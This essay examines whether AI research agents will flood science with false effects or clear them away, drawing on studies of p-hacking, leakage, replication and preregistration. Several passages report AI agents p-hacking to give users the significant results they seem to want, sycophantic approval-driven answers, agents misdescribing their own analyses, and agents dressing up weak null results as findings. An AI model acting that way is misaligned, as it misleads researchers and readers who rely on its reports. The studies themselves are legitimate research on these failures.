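Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment shows that a good theory in a paper's introduction is now very weak evidence for the result. It does not show that the patterns were false, since the signals had passed demanding tests. They did not test whether a model could also make excuses for failed replications, but a model that can give four reasons why a pattern exists can presumably give four reasons why somebody else failed to find it.

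But Barnes came up with the gassy tube without a language model. Novy-Marx and Velikov note that finance referees often insist on an economic story for a pattern the author has already found. They cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who compared predictors from peer-reviewed papers with predictors from plain data mining and found that both kinds kept only about half their predictive power in new data. If human theorizing gave readers little protection, they lose less than one might think when machines take it over.

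### The lean toward welcome answers

Developers usually train AI models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. Daley and colleagues think the Meta agent's p-hacking fits this pattern. More capable models may not solve the problem, and some evidence suggests that they are easier to sway.

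Models show a milder version of the same tendency even when nobody asks for a particular answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 language models the puzzles from recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. The human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, that an expected effect was absent, in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model proposed one much less often. For 90.6% of the papers with a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. The models also rated almost every idea as fairly good, whereas experts rated the weak ones harshly.

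But approval training may not be the cause. Bao and colleagues also tested base models, which have not had that training, and these did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Models may instead propose few null hypotheses because they learned from the scientific literature, where null results are scarce. If so, developers could not fix this just by rewarding less agreeable answers. The number of false effects also depends less on whether models propose null hypotheses than on whether they report null results when they get them.

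### Why a significant result is not like working code

AI agents have been very successful at writing software. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that this success does not carry over to empirical science, because it depends on the agent being able to check a program by running it. If the program is wrong, a test fails and the agent tries again. Each round rules out some wrong programs, so repeated attempts tend to lead to one that works.

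An agent with a dataset can also reanalyze it repeatedly, changing the sample, the controls or the model, without putting the hypothesis to any new test. A significant result may look like a passed test, even though the same data might also have yielded one for a false hypothesis. Further analysis therefore tends to add plausible explanations. To rule explanations out, somebody has to run an experiment for which they predict different outcomes, or repeat the study on new data. Readers of a fluent paper don't see the experiments that could have refuted its claim but that nobody ran or published.

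These problems predate AI agents. Fa and Culjak cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that no single experiment can establish a phenomenon, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that causal conclusions rest on assumptions that the same observational data cannot test. Researchers used to have time for only a limited number of analyses, so peer reviewers could at least partly cope. Agents remove that limit but don't supply more experiments. On this view, more capable agents make the problem worse because they produce plausible analyses faster.

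To show how easily AI agents can produce a requested result, Fa and Culjak had two agents analyse the same US health survey from 2017–18. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. The first agent reported that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 (p = 0.0006). The second reported no statistically significant association (p = 0.855).

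This demonstration is weaker than it looks. Another language model wrote the agents' instructions and told the second agent to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for little beyond age and sex, so the agents did not come up with all of the choices themselves. The two results also barely conflict, even though the agents reached opposite verdicts. In the same units, the 95% confidence interval of the "no association" analysis runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the other agent's estimate. A reader with both papers could reasonably conclude that there is a tiny association that the cruder analysis could not detect.

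The contrast with software is also somewhat overstated, because reanalysis can sometimes rule out a claim. Physicists didn't need a new detector to see that Weber's "simultaneous" signals were four hours apart. But reanalysis is much better at exposing bad claims than at establishing good ones, and Fa and Culjak's proposal relies on this difference.

They propose that researchers use agents mainly to try to falsify claims. Without experimental confirmation, an agent's finding in an empirical science should count as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion. Researchers who publish an observational study should include their best attempt to break each result. An agent would look for alternative explanations and run the checks most likely to eliminate an effect caused by, say, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of sample. Researchers would also submit an analysis that others can run,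 and reviewers would use their own agents to attack it. In effect, journals would ask for the kind of test that Rousseau's pathological scientist avoids.

Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their findings, but serious checks took time that they could spend writing another paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily. This is the best immediate objection to the premise that results will be produced faster than they can be tested, and it comes from two people who share that worry.

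Part of such a system already exists. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and can multiply these scores as it goes. If each score is valid given the earlier results, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 when there is no effect is at most 5%, however many tests POPPER runs. POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in a fraction of the time.

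But POPPER only analyses existing databases. One of its false positives came from a significant genetic association in a type of white blood cell, which looked like evidence of gene regulation where there was none. Making it easier to refute claims by reanalysis does not make experiments easier to run, so the worry seems strongest in subjects such as diet and depression, where data are plentiful and experiments are slow. Fa and Culjak themselves expect the problem to be temporary, because agents with automated laboratories could run the experiments.

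### What machine learning has already done to other sciences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from what happened as researchers in many sciences adopted machine learning over the past two decades. In machine learning, a program learns patterns from one set of data, and the researcher then tests its accuracy on another. If information about the test data gets into the training, an error called leakage, the measured accuracy is misleading, much as an exam score is misleading if the students have already seen the questions.

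Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. One review found leakage in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 18 of 122 papers on neuroimaging. These figures don't give a rate for science as a whole, because people are more likely to review a literature they already suspect.

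Papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves found leakage in four of these papers that nobody could have caught just by reading them. When they corrected it, the complex models were not substantially better.

*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, from AI as Normal Technology, blames hype more than carelessness. It describes researchers who expect a model to do well. If the model does badly, they assume they made a mistake and adjust the model. If it does well, they believe the result. Davis and Barnes treated their doubtful readings in much the same way.

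This can become a feedback loop, because an inflated result sets the standard for later papers and can crowd out sound work. Suppose a paper reports 95% accuracy because of leakage, on a task where 75% is the best anyone can achieve. A careful team that gets 74% will seem to have failed, and journals may reject its paper. Narayanan and Kapoor say frustrated researchers have told them privately that they find it impossible to publish good work for this reason. These private accounts can't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism is plausible, and correction is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that, after a paper fails to replicate, only 3% of the articles citing it mention the failure.

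A company that leaves bugs in its software will lose customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that scientists have little such reason to fix their code, and that peer reviewers rarely look at it. They compare producing more papers with AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. In a 2025 letter to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, they advise against further incentives to adopt AI and ask for more funding for reproducibility studies.

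Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington share the concern about volume, arguing in *The AI Scientist* that thousands of automated papers would make good work harder to find, even if machines could write rigorous ones. They also wrote that language models do not reason. That objection is no longer tenable, but their argument about volume does not depend on it.

Automation could reinforce false effects because models learn from the literature. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) measures the problem as the gap between the share of claims that the literature presents as successful and the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes these to be about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. An agent that reads only the positive papers may propose an idea that has already failed, such as ego depletion, the claim that using willpower leaves people with less of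 it, which a large preregistered study failed to confirm in 2016. If the agent's paper then joins the literature, later models will find even more apparent support. Chauhan also estimates that searching, writing and automated review together amplify the bias about 2.2 times, but the argument is better without that number, which is a product of three rough guesses, as Chauhan more or less admits.

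Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence shows that scientists can adopt a powerful tool faster than they learn to check it. But the errors on their list came from human researchers, mostly before agents existed, so they don't show whether agents will make more of them. Leakage is also well understood, so an agent could look for it in every new paper. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that re-running a data analysis is much easier than repeating a psychology experiment, and that researchers can avoid most of these errors once they know what to look for. One reader of *Could AI slow science?* objected that it describes AI like that of July 2025, while the optimists it answers are talking about much more capable systems.

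### Copies with the same blind spots

Making results easier to check will not help much if the checker makes the same mistake as the author. Laboratories confirmed polywater because they had copied a procedure that contaminated their samples. Agents that run on the same model could likewise repeat an error in analysis, and each repetition would look like a confirmation.

Bao and colleagues found some support for this. Hypotheses from ordinary chat models clustered, even when the models came from different companies. But hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as those of the human authors. This is a good reason to doubt that agents' ideas must all be alike, but agents with different ideas can still make the same errors. For example, two agents could propose different causes of depression and then mishandle the survey's missing answers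 in the same way.

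## The case that automated research would clear false effects away

Optimists start from the same fact as pessimists, which is that an analysis now costs almost nothing. The pessimists picture researchers using cheap analysis to find effects, and the optimists picture them using it to test effects. The argument below combines points from several people, some of whom doubt parts of it. At its strongest it has five premises:

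1. An agent has no career, prize or theory of its own to defend.
2. Reproductions and robustness checks that took months now take hours.
3. Researchers can blind an agent, reset it and run it again on altered data, which they cannot do with a person.
4. Software can log everything the agent tried.
5. Null results cost little to write up.

If all this is right, fewer false effects would enter the literature and those that did would leave much sooner.

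### An analyst with nothing to lose

Unlike Deryagin and Blondlot, an AI agent has no reputation to protect. Removing hopeful people from an experiment can also make the effect disappear. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies that found evidence that newborn chicks could learn statistical patterns. That evidence did not hold up once researchers automated the data collection, which prevented experimenters' expectations from influencing it.

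But the equipment in the chick study only collected data, whereas training may have made an AI agent sycophantic. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, raised this problem in Matt Grossmann's interview *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (2026). Although an agent has no career of its own, it may serve the career of a user who wants statistical significance. Hall tells his agent in standing instructions that he wants the right answer and doesn't care about significance, but he thinks a lasting fix would require changes to the training.

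Musslick and colleagues suggest that biases in automated systems may be easier to correct than biases in people. That seems plausible, since a developer can retrain a model more easily than anyone could have changed Blondlot's mind about N-rays. But someone still has to notice the bias and want to remove it.

### Checks in minutes

The second premise has the best evidence. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system in which a language model manages the work of fetching a paper's files, repairing broken code and running it, while fixed programs do the calculations. They tried it on 384 papers from three leading political science journals. For the 251 papers with usable data and code, the system typically took under ten minutes each, and it reproduced every coefficient in the main regression tables of 237. It could not check the other 133 because the authors had posted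 no files or the data were restricted.

Checks that take little effort can also expose problems that nobody suspected. In *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), Scott Cunningham describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run 96 specifications of a popular method for estimating the effects of policies. Estimates from identical specifications sometimes differed by a factor of five between statistical packages. The packages apparently handled a failed calculation differently. Some stopped, some passed on meaningless values, and some dropped, without warning, the control variables he had told them to use.

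However, reproduction shows only that the published numbers follow from the data and code. An analysis with a bad control variable will reproduce perfectly, as polywater did. Robustness checks go further by changing the analysis to see whether the result survives. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-analysed 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the claims, but only 72% of the statistically significant estimates held up in their robustness checks.

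### Hullman's dream and her warnings

In her February 2026 essay *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, considered what would happen if such checks became routine. The dream comes from the open science movement, which has long urged researchers to share data and code so others can check them. Few human reviewers have the patience to run a stranger's messy code, but an agent can do it for every submission. Hullman expects replication on new data to follow, once people let agents recruit participants through online survey platforms. One graduate student might then complete in a summer a large replication project that used to take years.

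She predicts that acceptance rates will drop at first, because AI reviewers will find many real errors that humans missed. Authors will respond by running the same checks throughout a project, and acceptance rates will recover. Published papers will be "safer", because fragile findings will be hard to publish however good the story. She thinks this may do little harm in machine learning, where researchers mostly make incremental improvements on public datasets. She is less sure about social psychology, where much of a paper's appeal comes from contradicting what people expect.

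Hullman also expects faster feedback on reforms. Advocates of preregistration, for example, have won support by promising that it would save science, without having to prove it. If papers and checks become quick to produce, journals could try a new rule and soon see how it affects the published record. In the longer term, she imagines groups of agents that propose, run and attack studies among themselves. She doesn't know whether this would lead to real rigour or just the appearance of it.

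She worries most that science will turn into a checklist and that "we will confuse what can be stress-tested with what is worth knowing". Journals that favor safe papers might also reject some real effects, because surprising results often look fragile at first.

Hullman tested automated reanalysis on one of her own papers, an experiment on how people label images when shown a model's uncertainty in different ways. She asked Claude Code to reproduce the results and then run a multiverse analysis, which tries many reasonable specifications instead of one. Claude Code did this much faster than she or a student could have, but it summarised the results by reporting how often they were significant across the specifications, as if the specifications were random draws.

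This is a mistake because the agent chose the specifications rather than drawing them at random, and they all use the same dataset. Suppose that 80 of 100 specifications leave out a variable, which creates a spurious effect, and the other 20 include it. The result will be significant in 80% of them, and the other 20% will be right. If the agent adds another 100 specifications that leave out the variable, the significant share rises to 90% without any new evidence.

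Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this error the "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* One alternative is to treat a result as possible if at least one justified specification produces it, but then the range of possible results depends on which specifications are justified. The paper cites a critic's reanalysis of a multiverse study that had reported widely varying results. Once the critic defined the exact question, many of the specifications no longer made sense, and those had produced much of the variation.

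Hullman deliberately gave Claude Code little guidance, so a better prompt might have prevented the bad summary. But she points out that many people building automated checks have no background in the study of research methods. If they build this mistake into a standard tool, it could appear in the tool's report on every paper.

### Hall's study of voting by mail

In 2020 Hall and three colleagues published a study of what happens when a state mails a ballot to every registered voter. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had switched to this system at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They found that turnout rose by about two percentage points and neither party gained much.

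In January 2026 Hall had Claude Code reproduce the study and extend it through the 2024 election. Claude first wrote a long instruction file based on the paper and its code. Claude Code then worked through the file in stages and finished in under an hour. Hall did little except tell it to continue. In *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall puts the cost at about $10, compared with roughly $1,040 for two days of a skilled graduate student's time.

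Graham Straus, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, then collected the new data by hand and checked the agent's work. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, report that the agent reproduced the original estimates exactly and correctly dated the switch in 29 of 30 California counties. Straus at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth because the official website was confusing. Where Straus and the agent had both collected election results, the two sets correlated above 0.999.

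The agent also gathered only 378 county-level election results for the new period, while Straus gathered 611. Most of the missing results came from races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. Their absence made little difference to the estimates because every county in those two states had already switched.

A less visible problem was that California had begun posting ballots to all voters in 2020. The agent still counted a county as having switched only if it had adopted a particular state programme, and did not mention the new law. Straus ran the analysis both ways. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets.

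| Outcome | Original study | Claude Code | Audit, old definition | Audit, all voters sent ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.9 (0.4) |
| Turnout | 2.1 (0.9) | 2.6 (0.6) | 2.3 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.8) |

For Democratic vote share, the choice of definition mattered much more than all the agent's data errors combined. The new definition is not clearly better, since it leaves almost no counties to compare after 2020. But a careful researcher would have told the reader about the choice. Hall thought most human assistants would have missed it too.

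The agent did worst when it went beyond the original study. It never ran the first follow-up analysis in its instructions, a comparison of the effects before and after 2018. It also didn't calculate turnout for 2022, although it had the numbers, and its description of one analysis didn't match its code. Straus and Hall judged these new analyses generally poor, though within the norm for political science papers.

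The audit is good evidence because Straus rebuilt the data without AI, but it covers only one paper, and Hall told Grossmann that it was close to a best case. The data were public and well organised, and the agent had an existing design to follow. Hall asked other AI systems to review the agent's work, and none of them found the miscoded county or the missing elections. Those systems dated from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. But their failure is a serious objection to the idea that AI can replace auditors like Straus, who needed several days for the audit.

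Hall proposes that every new empirical paper should come with proof that an agent has reproduced its results, which he says could make non-replicable research "structurally impossible to publish". That claim is too strong, because data and code without errors can still produce a false effect. His stronger proposal is to have agents update the voting study after every election, testing its claim each time on data that did not exist when the authors chose their analysis.

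### Blinding, logs and null results

Wood could give Blondlot's colleagues only three tries with the prism. A researcher could test an agent on null data a thousand times, using a fresh copy each time, and then use the results to correct its p-values. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, have already run large numbers of AI analysts on the same data while varying the models and prompts. Hall's prototype for browsing many AI-run studies could also blind the person choosing what to pursue by hiding which results are significant.

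Resetting an agent clears its memory of the last run but not its training, so it may still recognise a famous dataset and know what the published paper found. Researchers can disguise the variables, but an agent needs to know what each one means to choose sensible controls. Repetition also cannot remove an error that every run shares. In the simulation model that Bao and colleagues use, each study's estimate is the truth plus a shared bias plus random error, and doing more studies shrinks only the random error.

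Logs let outsiders see how a project developed, which readers rarely learn about a human team's work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. The logs helped show why. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

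A log is useful only if it is complete and published. Straus found that Claude Code had kept poor records of how it collected its data, possibly because the instructions had not asked for enough detail. Even a perfect log of one run would not show that the researcher had deleted nine earlier runs. *ACORN* (2026) proposes reporting norms to guard against such undisclosed analyses.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied readily wrote up null results. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. A study with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it four times out of five, so a reader who takes each null result at face value may dismiss something real. Many weak studies can still add up to good evidence if researchers publish all of them.

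Researchers also had reasons besides the work of writing to leave null results and checks unpublished. Hall put the files from his voting study online, and 70 people made copies that they could build on. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?*, he reports that he later had Claude Code look through the copies and that almost none contained any changes. Copying takes one click, so many of the 70 probably never intended to do more. But Hall blames the incentives, since academics get credit for original papers and very little for building on somebody else's.

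## The case that the outcome depends on what is rewarded and disclosed

Hall blamed incentives when almost nobody built on the files from his voting study, and the third view is that incentives will also shape how researchers use AI agents in general. Agents make it easier both to search for effects and to test them. Whether researchers do more searching or more testing will depend on what journals, universities and funders reward, and on how much of the search authors have to disclose. If so, the pessimists would be right about fields that reward positive results whether or not they hold up, and the optimists would be right about fields that reward being correct.

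### How honest labs drive out careful ones

The argument is older than AI agents. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 labs whose members never cheat. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which stands for the trouble it takes to avoid false positives, and all start at 75. Effort takes time:

chance of starting a study in each round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

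A lab at effort 75 starts a study in about 63% of rounds, and a lab at effort 1 starts one every round. Effort also determines how often a lab finds an effect that isn't there:

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. With power held at 0.8, an effort of 75 gives the usual false-positive rate of 5%, and an effort of 1 gives 67%.

In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true. Labs publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round one lab closes, and the most successful of ten labs drawn at random founds a new one with the same level of effort, apart from occasional small random changes. No lab chooses to be sloppy, but those that happen to put in less effort publish more and so found more new labs. Over a million rounds, effort falls towards the minimum.

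The false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are false, rose as effort fell. The rate calculated from the model's equations is 36% for labs at the starting effort and 88% for labs at the lowest. A lab at the lowest effort publishes nearly nine times as many papers as one at the starting effort. Because it runs more studies, it also reports 1.6 times as many real effects, so someone who counted only true discoveries would think the field was improving.

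Smaldino and McElreath then added replication under conditions that favored it. Journals published every replication, each worth half as much as a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained. Replications rose from 1% of labs' studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Fixing the share at 50% slowed the decline without stopping it. A simpler simulation showed that, with enough replication, careful labs did better on average than careless ones, but the few top labs were careless ones that nobody had caught. Effort fell in the main model because it copies the top labs.

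This result depends on how intense the competition is. The model picks the best of ten labs by reward alone, so methods that occasionally earn very high rewards by luck beat methods that earn more on average. Hiring committees in the model never read papers, though Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many real committees do. Their historical evidence is weaker than the simulation. In reviews of the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no improvement over time. Five decades of advice evidently achieved little, but the model predicts that methods get steadily worse, and the reviews don't show that.

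### What changes when agents do the work

The obvious change is that agents would make careful work quicker, but that alone would not rescue the field. If careful work became as quick as careless work, so that every lab started a study every round, careless labs would still publish 5.4 times as many papers, because 68% of their studies would come out positive, compared with 12.5% for labs at the starting effort.

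If journals also published null results and universities gave equal credit for them, each study would earn one paper whatever it found, so carelessness would bring no advantage. Any penalty for failed replications would then favour the careful labs. Smaldino and McElreath did not simulate this case, but the result follows from their equations. It is the best argument for the third view, because the same technology leaves a field's findings reliable or unreliable depending on the publishing rule.

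Agents could also make checks far more common. Smaldino and McElreath thought replication might work if scientists repeated every published study several times, which they called "ideal but implausible". Xu and Yang's system makes that much checking plausible when a check only means re-running a study's code, but re-running code on the same data would reproduce the false effects in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Detecting them requires new data, and agents have done much less to reduce the cost of collecting it.

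The last change is in how methods spread. In the model, a method spreads when one lab founds another, which takes years in real life. A prompt or an agent's default settings can reach thousands of users in a day. Bad habits could therefore spread faster, but developers can also give all their users a safeguard at once. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system in which ordinary program code, not the AI model, controls whether a stage of work may end. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections concerned selection of results, where the agent had run many analyses and its draft treated a non-significant one as a finding. Only one concerned a number with no traceable source. Whether researchers will choose a tool that can reject their findings again depends on what they are rewarded for.

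### What a robustness check is worth to an editor

Economists usually back up a main result with robustness checks. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell argue that editors learn less from such checks as searching gets easier. Sekeres sets out a simplified version in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*.

Suppose a journal asks for five favourable checks. Each check comes out favourable 5% of the time if the hypothesis is false and 50% of the time if it is true, and the editor initially gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. The author runs many checks and submits five favourable ones. Assuming the checks are independent, the editor should conclude the following:

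| Checks the author ran | Chance of finding five if the hypothesis is false | Chance if it is true | Editor's confidence that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 56% | Nearly 100% | 64% |
| 200 | 97% | Nearly 100% | 51% |

The rows differ only in the number of unreported checks, which the editor can't see because the submission looks the same in each. Often the author doesn't know the number either, because a chat with an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default, as *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out.

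Journals could respond by demanding more checks. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb reports the working paper's estimate of how many they would need. An agent reproduced a paper's main result in 14 minutes, whereas the fastest human reanalysis in a comparison set took 40 hours, which makes testing about 172 times faster. To hold the false discovery rate at 5%, a journal that used to see 50 checks would have to require about 7,000. The estimate rests on a single timing, and Fishman and Sekeres use it to argue that counting checks no longer works, not to recommend that journals require 7,000.

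They also argue that a stricter significance threshold does worse than wider disclosure, because researchers respond by searching longer. *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026) offers a more hopeful result, deriving thresholds that stay valid after researchers have adjusted their p-hacking to them. In medicine, the threshold would be 0.01 instead of 0.05. But the right threshold depends on the amount of searching, so it would presumably have to be lower still for agents.

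Sekeres would prefer to have the editor choose the checks. The journal and the author agree on a list of reasonable specifications before anyone sees results, and the editor draws some at random after the author submits. With the numbers above, one favourable check drawn this way raises the editor's confidence from 50% to 91%, however many checks the author ran in private. Five favourable checks that the author picked from 200 would raise it far less.

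Journals could afford such audits. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents assessed the robustness of ten published papers for $28 to $96 each. The audits would also find claims that weaken when the analysis changes. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 324 papers. Among claims that agents could reproduce, average support was 81% when the agents kept to the paper's own specification, 64% when they changed one choice, and 47% when they changed at least three. We would expect this drop if authors had picked favourable specifications, though some of the alternatives may simply have been worse analyses.

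Random audits also have weak points, which Sekeres discusses. If the author writes the list after seeing which checks pass, drawing from it at random doesn't help. Specifications that share a dataset also share its flaws, so they can all pass together. The author can also search over hypotheses instead of specifications. If each false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing a complete audit, an agent that screens 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes.

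### Committing before the result can exist

Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to a plan. That protection disappears when an experiment takes seconds. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, examines studies that use AI agents as participants, for example in economic games. She simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen, under 2,430 specifications that varied the model, the prompt, the question, the presentation of the number and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring, through no effect, to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could even have picked three models from different companies that gave the same result and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

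Vaccaro's template has researchers register the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. If they plan to try several models or prompts, they must list them all and report every result. This stops them from picking among results after registration, but they can still run the whole experiment in an afternoon beforehand and register only the version that works. The template therefore also includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried before registering, which helps only if they answer honestly.

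Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this is exactly when researchers need it, because expense no longer holds them back. She seems right that the need is greater, but the economists are right that preregistration offers less protection in such cases. The protection is weaker still without an outside registry. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calls its predictions preregistered based on dated files in the project's own repository, which give outsiders no independent proof of the date.

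Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to restore the missing protection in studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researcher registers the whole procedure and a list of eligible future models, then runs the procedure on the first of these to be released. The researcher can't tune a prompt against that model beforehand because it doesn't exist yet at registration.

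The team tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such models were publicly available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models. A configuration counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks would have failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also followed its own protocol, registering on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it.

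On the diaries, a configuration that had crossed the bar once crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, only slightly above the baseline of 24% for all valid runs. Most of those hacks were therefore probably luck, and almost any fresh measurement would have exposed them. On the reviews, the repeat rate was 26% against a baseline of 12%, which suggests that models share some errors. A hack that exploits a shared error can still cross the bar on a new model.

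The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher chose the configuration strategically, and at least half when all the models came from one company, though those samples were small. It detected real effects about as well as a repeat measurement with the old model. The wait would have averaged about two weeks. But a researcher could register twenty studies and publish the one that works. The protocol also doesn't help with an ordinary dataset, because a new model running the same regression on the same health survey will get the same p-value. For that case, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, logs the agent's search and then tests the winning method on data held back from the search. This works as long as nobody resumes the search after seeing that result.

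Vaccaro wants journals and conferences to require preregistration, or at least to make authors explain its absence, and wants funders to consider making it a condition of grants, as some do for clinical trials. It is unclear whether any of them adopted such a rule for AI agents in 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the top five economics journals are experimenting with a different approach, an AI tool called Refine that looks for errors. One of its creators says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that top journals' referees had already reviewed. Such a tool makes mistakes riskier for authors, but it can't count the analyses they discarded. A preregistration rule could also be misused, and Hullman's *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) warns against treating preregistration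 and robustness as sufficient signs of good science.

### Where the three views part

The third view, that the outcome depends on incentives, can be tested. If it is right, the same agent should behave quite differently when its instructions, its rewards or the disclosure rules change. If agents mislead people under every rule, the pessimists are closer to the truth, and if agents resist pressure to mislead, the optimists are. Five factual questions separate the views.

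1. Do agents select on significance? An agent that reports effects in null data no more often than a single planned test would makes cheap searching much less dangerous.
2. Do they bend to the user? Agents have no careers to protect, but that is little help if they adopt the hopes of people who do.
3. Do they give up a claim when the evidence goes against it? Blondlot never did, and a false effect lasts longer when its author can always produce another excuse.
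4. Are their confirmations independent? A hundred agents that share an error add almost nothing to one.
5. Can checking keep pace? Agents may re-run an analysis in minutes, but many false effects will fall only to new data.

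## How often people and agents find significance where there is no effect

Researchers can run an agent on null data as often as they like, but no psychologist will analyse hundreds of null datasets believing each is real. Our evidence about people therefore comes from simulations and attempts to repeat published work.

### Four ordinary liberties

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated a researcher who compared groups of 20 people drawn from the same population, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. The researcher could take up to four liberties that were common in psychology at the time. For each combination of liberties, they drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

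| Liberty taken | Null samples with a significant result |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes, then test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Few psychologists then regarded any of these liberties as cheating. Each one alone raises the false positive rate modestly, but a researcher who combines them can test every outcome at either sample size, with any of the controls and any comparison of conditions, which allows up to 72 analyses. If all 72 were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 97%. The actual chance is 61% because the analyses share much of their data.

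Testing the data repeatedly as they come in also raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each further person per group, and stops at significance or at 50 people per group will find a significant effect 22% of the time when none exists. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at the results.

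"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment designed to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track that came with Windows 7. After adjusting for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). The numbers were accurate, but the first write-up left out the analyses that found no significant effect, including the one that did not adjust for father's age.

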